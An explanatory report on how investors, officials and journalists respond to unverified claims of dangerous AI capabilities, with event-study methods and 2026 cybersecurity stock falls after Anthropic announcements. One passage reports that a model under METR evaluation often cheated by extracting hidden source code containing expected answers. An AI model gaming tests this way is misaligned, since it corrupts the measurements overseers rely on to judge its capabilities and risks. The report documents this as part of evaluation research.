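# How markets, governments and the media react to unverified claims of dangerous AI capabilities

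## What counts as an unverified claim, and who has to act on it

An unverified capability claim is a public statement, leak or rumour about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do that circulates before any independent party has published a test. The claims with the largest effects concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, chiefly breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological weapons. Investors, officials and journalists often react within days, while independent tests tend to come later, if at all.

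An unverified claim can still be true and important, which makes it hard to know how to act on it. To judge how far to trust such a claim, it helps to ask who made it, what evidence is public, and who has checked it. The source matters because the party that knows most about a model is normally the company selling it, which has a commercial interest in how the claim is received. Public evidence matters because a launch announcement that only asserts a result gives outsiders no test to rerun. A check counts for more when the checker was free to publish an unfavorable result.

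The answers sort claims into four grades of evidence:

1. A rumour or leak, which nobody with a name vouches for. Example: the talk of broken encryption that spread in late 2026.
2. A developer's bare statement. Example: OpenAI's remark, taken without the tests behind it, that its deep research tool was close to helping novices make known biological threats before the company added safeguards.
3. A developer's statement with evidence that others can reproduce. Example: Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark, to test its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
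4. A published independent evaluation. Example: the British government's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

The OpenAI and LAB-Bench examples both appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company rules by a nonprofit that tests AI models. A claim remains unverified until someone publishes an independent evaluation of it, even if reproducible evidence makes a check possible.

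Even then, the check covers only what the testers tried. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute said its simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would get into well-defended systems. Anyone who repeats the result as a claim about banks or power stations is making an unverified claim.

### What the claims are about

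A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program or sit behind other protections, so "the model found a thousand vulnerabilities" is a much weaker claim than "the model wrote a thousand working exploits". A real intrusion is harder still. Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute points out that these exercises test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

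Biological claims need a different kind of test, because nobody can responsibly let a model help make a weapon. Testers instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model than with other tools such as a search engine. In the simplest design, they split volunteers into two groups and subtract one success rate from the other. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers finish a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and 8 of 40 finish it with a search engine. The uplift is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. But the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is also nearly 10 points, so a trial of 80 people couldn't reliably distinguish a modest real effect from luck.

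The comparison group matters as much as the headcount. According to METR's survey, OpenAI's rule measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. On either rule a new model gets credit for whatever earlier chatbots could already do. That may be the right way to track the total danger. It is a poor guide to what one more release adds, which is usually what an investor or an official wants to know. The method is not settled either. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, the US standards agency asked for comments on a first public draft of its guidance, with a deadline of 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

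Most developers report tests of their own models in a document called a system card. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. One reason the UK government gave for founding a testing body was that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency.

Many system cards also measure the model against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it examined in December 2025, some of which may have changed since. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had a "High" level for models that significantly increase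 existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level for those that open a new one. A company that announces a "High" model is therefore reporting a judgment against a rule it wrote itself, and the rule usually depends on a loose term like "meaningful" or "significantly". Microsoft defended this looseness as flexibility while the science is young. xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores.

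### The testers and their independence

Three bodies do much of the outside testing that the public hears about. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has run cyber tests on AI models since that year, so it can compare new models with old ones on the same tasks. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is responsible for voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, among other things. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a private nonprofit that began by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer and now also studies whether developers could lose control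 of them.

None of them owns the models it tests, so developers decide whether to grant access. The AI Security Institute credited its joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI to in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies had not made public. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, added that similar US organisations did get access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so this was hardly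 a complete break.

Money is also a problem, though a smaller one than access. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. The British institute is one of METR's funders, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

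Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators publish. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it conceded that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part without a veto over the public report. But any of them could have left silently partway through, and METR acknowledged that, to maintain a good working relationship, it left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

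The Associated Press reported that the American government's testing centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. The centre's web page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, and the draft guidance on uplift appeared after the story, but neither replaces a public test of a new American model. Most outside testing depends on a developer's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies select, which is an overstatement given what the British institute has published.

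### Why the check comes late

Outsiders often do not have access to the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 family to a small group. Restricting a release may well be prudent, but it also excludes most of the people who could test the claim that prompted the restriction.

A responsible company has most reason to withhold the evidence that would best convince a sceptic. If a developer describes a vulnerability before the software's makers have fixed it, attackers can read the description too. Publishing a biological protocol is worse, because human bodies can't be patched as software can. But when a company withholds its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it has any. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, calls for secure infrastructure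 that would let third parties test a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft.

Testers must also specify whether they are testing a model or a system. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines the model as the trained network and the system as everything built around it, including filters and the user interface. One model can be used in many systems with different risks. OpenAI gave METR both the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, and a finding about the version without guardrails may not hold for the product that customers use.

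Good tests are also slow. The British institute's main cyber exercise is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Some outside testers get more than twenty working days with a model before its release, while others get less than a week or no access at all.

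Even evaluators who get time with a model may not get a clear answer about its capabilities. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR declined to call any of its figures robust.

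Sometimes the evidence needed to judge a claim becomes available only later. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic had concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with this conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Although Anthropic's claim was about safety rather than danger, an outsider in February would have had to wait until spring for a sound reason to believe it.

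### Unverified in public, or unverified by anyone

Officials can sometimes test a model before the public can, so a claim that looks untested to a newspaper reader may look different to them. The British institute had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces arrangements for the American centre to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Among private testers, METR (2026) restricts information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

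A government that receives a private briefing on a model has not necessarily tested it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government the models' capabilities before launch and began with a limited preview at the government's request. Officials in that position may have run their own experiments or only heard the developer's claim in private, and the public record rarely shows which. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a later refusal to hand over key documents about it. When a government moves quickly after an announcement, outsiders should therefore be slow to assume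 either that it relied on the developer's public claim or that it had further evidence.

### Who has to decide before the results arrive

Investors have the least time to act, because prices move while they are deciding. They must guess both whether a claim is true and how it would affect a company's profits if true. Suppose a shareholder thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true and would cut a security firm's value by 30% if so. A 6% fall in the share price (0.2 × 30%) is then reasonable, even though the claim is probably false. A drop before any test therefore doesn't prove that investors were gullible, though a 25% drop would need some explanation beyond those beliefs.

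Regulators and ministers can act before a claim is verified, by warning the operators of vulnerable systems, asking a developer to limit a release, or restricting exports, or they can wait for a test. If the claim is true, waiting leaves organisations less time to repair their software. Acting on a false alarm costs money and makes the next warning less believable. Some measures are worth taking whether or not the claim is true. For example, after its Mythos Preview test, the British institute recommended regular security updates, tight control over who can log in, and proper logging.

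Journalists decide whether to run the story immediately and how to word it. In the headline, they must choose between stating the claim as fact ("The model can break into banks") and attributing it ("The company says the model can break into banks"). The testers are the obvious people to ask, but some have signed agreements that stop them from answering.

Rival developers have to decide whether to announce a similar ability, hurry a release or hold one back. They can try the same kind of task on their own unreleased models the same day, which gives them a fair idea of whether the claim is plausible well before the public can judge it.

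## How the market's reaction to a claim is measured

A share price may move on the day of an AI announcement for unrelated reasons. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of the change is due to the news. They work out how the price would normally have moved that day, given what the rest of the market did, and attribute the difference between that and the actual move to the news. The difference is easy to calculate, but showing that the news caused it is much harder, and for AI claims it is sometimes impossible.

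### The event study, step by step

The researcher starts by identifying day 0, the first trading day on which investors could have acted on the news. If a company announces the news after the exchange has closed, day 0 is the next trading day. The researcher then measures the reaction over an event window, which is a run of days around day 0. A window written [−1, +1] covers day 0 and the trading days immediately before and after it.

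Next comes an estimate of how the share normally behaves. Using an earlier stretch of days, the researcher fits a line called the market model:

r = a + b × m + e

Here r is the share's return on a given day and m is the return of a broad market index. The number a is the share's expected return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. With a b of 2, a share tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. The residual, e, is the part of the share's return that a and b don't explain. The earlier stretch should end well before the event, so that early trading on the news doesn't distort the estimate of normal behaviour. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of companies that became eligible for certain stock indices, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event.

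The abnormal return (AR) is the actual return minus the return expected from the movement of the market:

AR = r − (a + b × m)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the L days of the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR):

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + AR_L

Finally, the researcher compares the total with the share's ordinary ups and downs. If s is the standard deviation of the daily residuals in the earlier period, then:

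t = CAR ÷ (s × √L)

Values of t beyond about 2 in either direction arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, and researchers conventionally call them statistically significant.

With several events, the researcher averages the returns and divides by the standard error of that average to get a t-statistic. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) applies this kind of test to 54 incidents that companies had formally disclosed. The average return over the event window was −3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%. The standard error is 9.36% ÷ √54, or 1.27%, which gives a t of −2.41. Five incidents with the same average and standard deviation would have given a t of −0.7.

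### A worked example: Nvidia in January 2025

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that shares in the chip company Nvidia fell 17.0% between the close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia has an a of 0, a b of 2 and a daily residual standard deviation of 3%. Then:

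- Expected return: 0 + 2 × (−1.5%) = −3.0%
- Abnormal return: −17.0% − (−3.0%) = −14.0%
- Size in standard deviations: −14.0 ÷ 3 = −4.7

If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a fall this large would happen less than once in several hundred thousand trading days. Real share prices have extreme days far more often, especially when companies report earnings, so these odds shouldn't be taken literally. Even so, ordinary day-to-day variation is a poor explanation for the fall.

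The assumed b makes little difference here. A b of 1 gives an abnormal return of −15.5%, and a b of 3 gives −12.5%. The choice of benchmark matters more. The SOX index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1% the same day, and if Nvidia normally moves one for one with that index, its abnormal return shrinks to −7.9%. But this figure measures only how much worse Nvidia did than other chip companies, many of which had been hit by the same news.

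The calculation shows that something unusual happened to Nvidia or its industry that day, but not what caused it. It also doesn't show how strongly investors believed any particular claim, because the size of a price change depends both on how likely they think the claim is and on how much it would change the company's value if true. A 14% fall could mean that investors gave a 28% chance to a claim that would halve Nvidia's value, or that they were certain of a claim that would reduce it by 14%. This is a serious limitation for unverified claims, because one would like to know how strongly investors believe them.

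### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Most commentators blamed Nvidia's fall on R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released on 20 January. The release came with claims that R1 was nearly as capable as the best Western models and that DeepSeek had trained it for a small fraction of their cost.

Outsiders could check the first claim almost at once, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and anyone with the hardware could run it. They could also estimate the cost of serving R1 to customers, but the training cost was harder to verify. The published figure for the base model was $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, whereas Stanford's AI Index had estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $79 million. Taboga points out that the cost-effectiveness to which markets reacted was mostly self-reported,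 and that later analyses raised doubts about it. On this account, the less verifiable claim caused most of the market losses, because if a leading model needed so little computing power, investors had been expecting too much demand for chips.

Prices did not move much until 24–27 January, after early adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Investors may have wanted evidence of R1's ability before they took its cost seriously, or most of them may not have heard of it. The delay is consistent with both explanations, and it makes the event hard to date. A [−1, +1] window around R1's release on 20 January misses the fall. A researcher who moves day 0 to 27 January will capture it, but the usual t-statistic is then no longer valid, because she chose the date for its price fall.

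Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released on 16 July 2026. The reaction to K3 was almost immediate. These are price changes from the close on the first date to the close on the last, with no adjustment for the market:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
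| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indices appear to have fallen by the same amount both times, although the first fall took one trading day and the second took two. The losses were spread very differently across companies. In July 2026, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese developers that competed directly with Moonshot, lost the most. K3 came with no claim of startlingly cheap training, and Moonshot priced it much like other leading models. Taboga interprets the losses as a response to the arrival of another credible supplier, which was a greater threat to similar developers than to chipmakers.

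The market model supports part of this reading. With the same illustrative values as before, Nvidia's expected return in the K3 window is −3.0% and its abnormal return is −1.6%. The two-day standard deviation is 3% × √2, or 4.2%, so the fall is less than half a standard deviation larger than expected. Zhipu's 35% fall in two days is extreme by any plausible benchmark.

Taboga nevertheless warns against treating any of these figures as causal effects. Both windows were in an earnings season, and the July one also coincided with a wider repricing of semiconductor shares and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Because other news can reduce or increase the measured reaction, Taboga does not treat the raw falls even as upper bounds on the releases' effects.

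### Studies of many releases

Crashes become famous because prices fell, so they reveal little about how investors usually react. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) avoided this problem in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* by compiling a calendar of releases from March 2024 to March 2026. It contains 29 events from what they call frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other developers.

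Researchers measured each American company's exposure to AI use, meaning how closely its weekly share return followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Before each model release, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of companies with the highest exposure and sold the fifth with the lowest. This portfolio should have gained if the release was good news for companies that benefit from AI use.

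From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the portfolio gained 1.73% on average (t = 3.31). Subtracting the return predicted by the market model reduced the gain to 1.23% (t = 2.12). When the economists also allowed for other common patterns in share returns, such as differences between large and small companies and the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, the gain fell to 0.93% (t = 1.80), which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The equivalent figure for the other developers' releases was 0.25% (t = 0.72). The evidence for a reaction to frontier releases is therefore decent but not overwhelming, and it depends a good deal on which returns count as normal.

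In February 2026 Anthropic publicised the use of its Claude models to modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language on which many banks still depend. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) studied the market's reaction using a sample of 31 companies: eight that sell services for old systems; sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies; and seven large software companies as controls. Gong used the controls' average return as the benchmark instead of a broad index, and set day 0 at 24 February.

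Over [−1, +1], the service companies had an average cumulative abnormal return of −6.39%, against −2.61% for the financial companies. Over [0, +1], which leaves out the day before the chosen event date, the figures were −0.92% and +0.26%. About 5.5 percentage points of the service companies' loss therefore came on that day, Monday 23 February. Gong rightly notes that the service companies did worst in every window, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on whether the window includes that day.

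Monday's price moves also had more than one possible cause. A Citrini Research scenario in which AI caused mass unemployment and a market crash had spread widely online on Sunday. The financial site Fintool linked IBM's 13% fall on Monday both to that scenario and to Anthropic's COBOL announcement. IBM was one of Gong's eight service companies, and its fall alone accounts for roughly 1.6 percentage points of the group's average loss.

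The control companies used as the benchmark have an average abnormal return of zero by construction, but trading in their shares was roughly a quarter above normal over the three days around the event, so investors may have been reassessing those companies too. If the controls fell on the same news, the method understates how much the service companies lost. The analysis should be treated as exploratory, as Gong presents it.

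### News about AI risk

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to the subject of dangerous AI. It tests whether shares that are sensitive to a type of AI-risk news earn higher average returns as compensation for that risk, whereas an event study measures how prices change when news arrives.

Shen built daily measures of news about four kinds of risk from 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to returns. A portfolio that bought the shares most sensitive to it and sold the least sensitive earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month after adjustment for standard factors. Its peaks mostly matched news about regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so investors may have cared more about the policy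 than about the misinformation.

Neither of the two categories closest to dangerous capabilities, "privacy and security" and "malicious use", showed a reliable premium. Investors may still react to such news. A harm that falls on a few companies can move their shares sharply on the day but carry no premium, because investors can protect themselves by holding many different shares.

### Bond yields and fear of catastrophe

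Share prices reflect the profits of particular companies. Some economists have looked instead at long-term government bonds, whose yields might respond to beliefs about the future in general. In principle, people who expect either enormous abundance or human extinction have less reason to save, so they would demand higher interest to lend money for decades. A convincing warning of catastrophe should then raise long-term yields.

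In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found that yields on long-term US Treasury bonds fell around the dates of 30 major AI releases from four developers between November 2022 and December 2025, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that contributors to a crowdsourced forecast treated as good news about the rate of AI progress.

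Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models, many of them open, meaning that anyone could download their weights. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for the median closed model and rose by about the same amount for the median open one. When all the releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero. The difference could mean that investors think open models are more likely to bring disaster or abundance, although open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren allows that businesses may instead borrow more to build on open models, or that the release dates may coincide with other market news.

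Even a clear fall in bond yields would be hard to interpret. The economics blog post *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes a paper in which Caleb Maresca models AI that can do most human work. In his model, annual growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. If the same belief can push yields up or down, yields are a poor gauge of whether investors fear AI.

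### The missing study of danger claims

As of early December 2026, no event study of share prices around danger claims themselves appears to have been published. Taboga compares two commercial releases. Borri and colleagues use a calendar that ends on 5 March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at finding software flaws. Gong's main event is about modernising old software, and Shen measures general news about AI risk.

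The nearest substitute, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), doesn't use share prices. It examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Mythos Preview. It compares the software vulnerabilities disclosed by companies with access and by Chinese and Russian technology companies without it. Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the second group. The study measures what the model did in use, which is arguably more important than what investors thought of it, but it doesn't measure how investors responded to the claim.

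A proper study would need a list of danger claims, including those that got little attention, compiled without looking at how prices moved afterward. It would also need comparable releases that had no warning attached. Without that comparison, a fall in security companies' shares might only mean that investors expected a strong new product to compete with them. Share prices could also move in either direction, because a model that can break into computers might replace some security products and increase demand for others. The average price change across the industry could therefore be near zero even if investors took the claim very seriously.

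### What breaks the method

Information often gets out before the official date. Borri and colleagues found that their portfolio was already rising in the days before frontier releases. According to Björkegren, a prediction market on the timing of OpenAI's GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. The problem is worse for Mythos Preview. Mosk notes that Glasswing's launch partners were already using the model in March 2026, and that their vulnerability disclosures nearly doubled that month. By the public announcement on 7 April, staff at several listed companies knew a good deal about the model.

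A longer window would catch early trading and late reactions. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that cybersecurity shares fell sharply on the Thursday after Anthropic's Tuesday announcement in April 2026, which is too late for a [0, +1] window. But longer windows also include more noise. For a share with a daily residual standard deviation of 3%, an abnormal return has to exceed about 6% over one day to pass the usual significance test, about 10% over three days, and about 33% over the 31 days of Björkegren's window. A rumour may also have no clear starting date, as with the talk of broken encryption before cryptocurrencies fell in December 2026.

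The longer the window, the more other news it contains. AI developers release models so often that their event windows run into one another. The calendar of Borri and colleagues lists five frontier releases between 12 November and 11 December 2025. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI putting pressure on software shares with separate releases in the same week of February. Björkegren handled overlaps with a regression that treats the change in yield on each day as the sum of contributions from every release nearby:

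change in yield on day t = μ + (sum of α_s for every release s days away) + error

Here μ is the average daily trend and α_s is the typical effect s days after a release, or before it if s is negative. This works if the effects add up. It doesn't account for other kinds of news, such as a war or an inflation report, and it can't separate the effects of two pieces of information in the same announcement. For example, the Mythos Preview announcement both claimed a dangerous ability and said that security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would get to use the model.

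There are also too few events. If a danger claim lowered the share prices of exposed companies by 3% on average, and the results varied as much as they did across the 54 cyber incidents, a study would need about 39 claims to expect a t-statistic of 2. Finding 39 prominent claims with clear dates would be difficult, and finding that many on quiet days would be even harder.

It is tempting to make up the numbers by adding more companies. Eight companies that react to one announcement are not eight independent tests, however, because whatever else happened that day probably affected all of them. The usual standard error looks at how much the companies differ from one another, and a shock that moves them all equally leaves those differences unchanged. If the abnormal returns of N companies have a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is larger by a factor of:

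√[(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)]

Gong's eight service companies had an average return of −6.39%, with a standard error of 1.40% and a t-statistic of about −4.6. If the companies' returns had an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the true standard error would be 2.1 times as large and the t-statistic would be about −2.2. A safer approach is to treat the group as one portfolio and compare its return with its own returns on ordinary days. This accounts for the correlation, but the result still comes from a single event.

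The last obstacle matters most for judging whether markets reward developers for overstating danger. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. Taboga used futures on their expected share prices, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and fell by 1.8% and 5.0%, but he cautions that few people may trade them and that their returns are not comparable with those of ordinary shares. The share prices of large investors are an imperfect substitute. Amazon holds stakes in both developers, Alphabet in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. If such a stake made up 5% of an investor's value, a 10% rise in the stake's value would lift the investor's shares by only 0.5%, well within a normal day's movement. Event studies can therefore measure how a claim affected a developer's listed competitors, suppliers and potential victims, but mostly can't measure how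 it affected the developer that made it.

### Why a later reversal proves little

When a share falls on an alarming claim and then recovers, investors may appear to have panicked. DeepSeek seems a good example. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected demand for chips to shrink turned out to be wrong. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025, and a year later its quarterly revenue had grown to $82 billion. Taboga argues that this happened because cheaper AI led people to use far more of it.

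Investors may have made a reasonable bet even if the price later recovers. A claim that has a 20% chance of being true and would cut a company's value by 30% justifies a fall in its shares from $100 to $94. If the claim proves false, as it does four times out of five, the price returns to $100 and someone who bought at $94 gains 6.4%. If it proves true, the price drops to $70 and the buyer loses 25.5%. On average the buyer neither gains nor loses, so $94 was the right price, even though the first reaction reverses in 80% of cases.

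If most alarming claims are false, most reactions to them will reverse, even when investors are sensible. Evidence of overreaction would have to come from the average over many claims. If investors reliably overreact, buying after each fall should make money even after counting the times the claim was true. A short record can easily mislead. Anyone who looked at only four false alarms in the example above would see four recoveries and conclude that investors always panic, because the rare and costly true claim had not yet occurred. A recovery can also have causes unrelated to the claim, such as a good earnings report, and these become harder to rule out the longer the recovery takes.

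## Cybersecurity shares and the Claude announcements of early 2026

Nobody has published a full study of danger claims, but three events in early 2026 allow a rough, small one. Within seven weeks, investors sold the same group of shares three times after news about Anthropic's Claude models. The shares were mostly in companies that protect computers, networks and user accounts. On 20 February Anthropic launched a tool that looks for flaws in software. On 26 March a leak revealed Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that a draft by Anthropic described as a serious cyber risk. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing.

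### What Anthropic claimed, and on what evidence

The February product, Claude Code Security, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, which a person then reviews, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). Older scanners usually work from a database of rules about common flaws, as SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) explains. Anthropic said Claude instead traced how data moves through a program, as a human researcher would. According to Quinn, in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, the company also said the tool had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, but the tool could not detect or stop a live intrusion.

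This was a developer's bare statement, the second of the four grades of evidence, although business customers in the limited preview could try the tool on their own code. It was also barely a danger claim, because Anthropic presented flaw-finding as a help to defenders and left readers to infer that attackers might want the same skill.

The March claim was more alarming and had weaker support. Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Quartz added that, according to the draft, the model outperformed every competitor at cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on several benchmarks, but was expensive to run and had no launch date. Anthropic blamed human error for the exposure. A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were testing it,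 and called it "a step change" in performance.

That confirmation raised the evidence for the model's existence to the second grade, but the specific cyber claims still rested on a leak, the lowest grade. The leaked document was a draft of a public announcement, so it deserved about as much trust as the announcement would have, even though leaked documents can be more candid than published ones.

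On 7 April Anthropic said publicly that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the abilities of Mythos could "reshape cybersecurity". The partners in Project Glasswing would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to CRN, they included the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Two of the largest security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also took part, and executives at both praised the model publicly. Their companies had used it, which gives their praise some weight, but they were Anthropic's partners rather than independent testers, and most outsiders couldn't run the model.

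### How far the shares fell

Press reports of these falls differ by several percentage points, mainly because they use prices from different times of day. For 27 March, DigitalToday reported a 6.0% fall in CrowdStrike's shares before the market opened. Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) reported a fall of more than 7.8% in early trading, and ShareCompare (2026) reported 5.4% at 15:15 GMT. The shares closed down 5.9%. On 10 April, the broker XTB (2026) reported both CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks down about 7% during the session, but CrowdStrike closed down 4.0%.

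Weekly figures can also mislead. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* reported that Palo Alto Networks fell more than 10% over the week and attributed part of the drop to a weak earnings report. Nearly all of the week's drop came before Anthropic's launch. The shares lost 6.8% on 18 February alone and only 1.5% on the 20th.

Closing prices avoid most of these problems. The table below uses Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026) for CrowdStrike, Stock Alarm (2026) for Palo Alto Networks, and Fund Library's *Zscaler Inc. (ZS : NSD)* (2026) for Zscaler, a cloud security company. Zscaler's figure for 9 April comes from CRN, whose closing prices for the other two companies that day match the price tables to the cent. CrowdStrike's figure for 20 February comes from Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security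 Stocks Fall*, which gives it only as "nearly 8%". The market's movements come from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) and its reports for 20 February, 27 March, 9 April and 10 April.

The first figure in each cell is the change from the previous close. The figure in brackets is that change minus the change in the S&P 500, which assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the market.

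| 2026 | S&P 500 | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | +0.7% | about −8% (−9%) | −1.5% (−2.2%) | −5.5% (−6.2%) |
| 23 February | −1.0% | −9.8% (−8.8%) | −3.1% (−2.0%) | −10.3% (−9.3%) |
| 27 March | −1.7% | −5.9% (−4.2%) | −6.0% (−4.3%) | n/a |
| 9 April | +0.6% | −7.5% (−8.1%) | −3.9% (−4.5%) | −11.4% (−12.0%) |
| 10 April | −0.1% | −4.0% (−3.9%) | −6.7% (−6.6%) | n/a |

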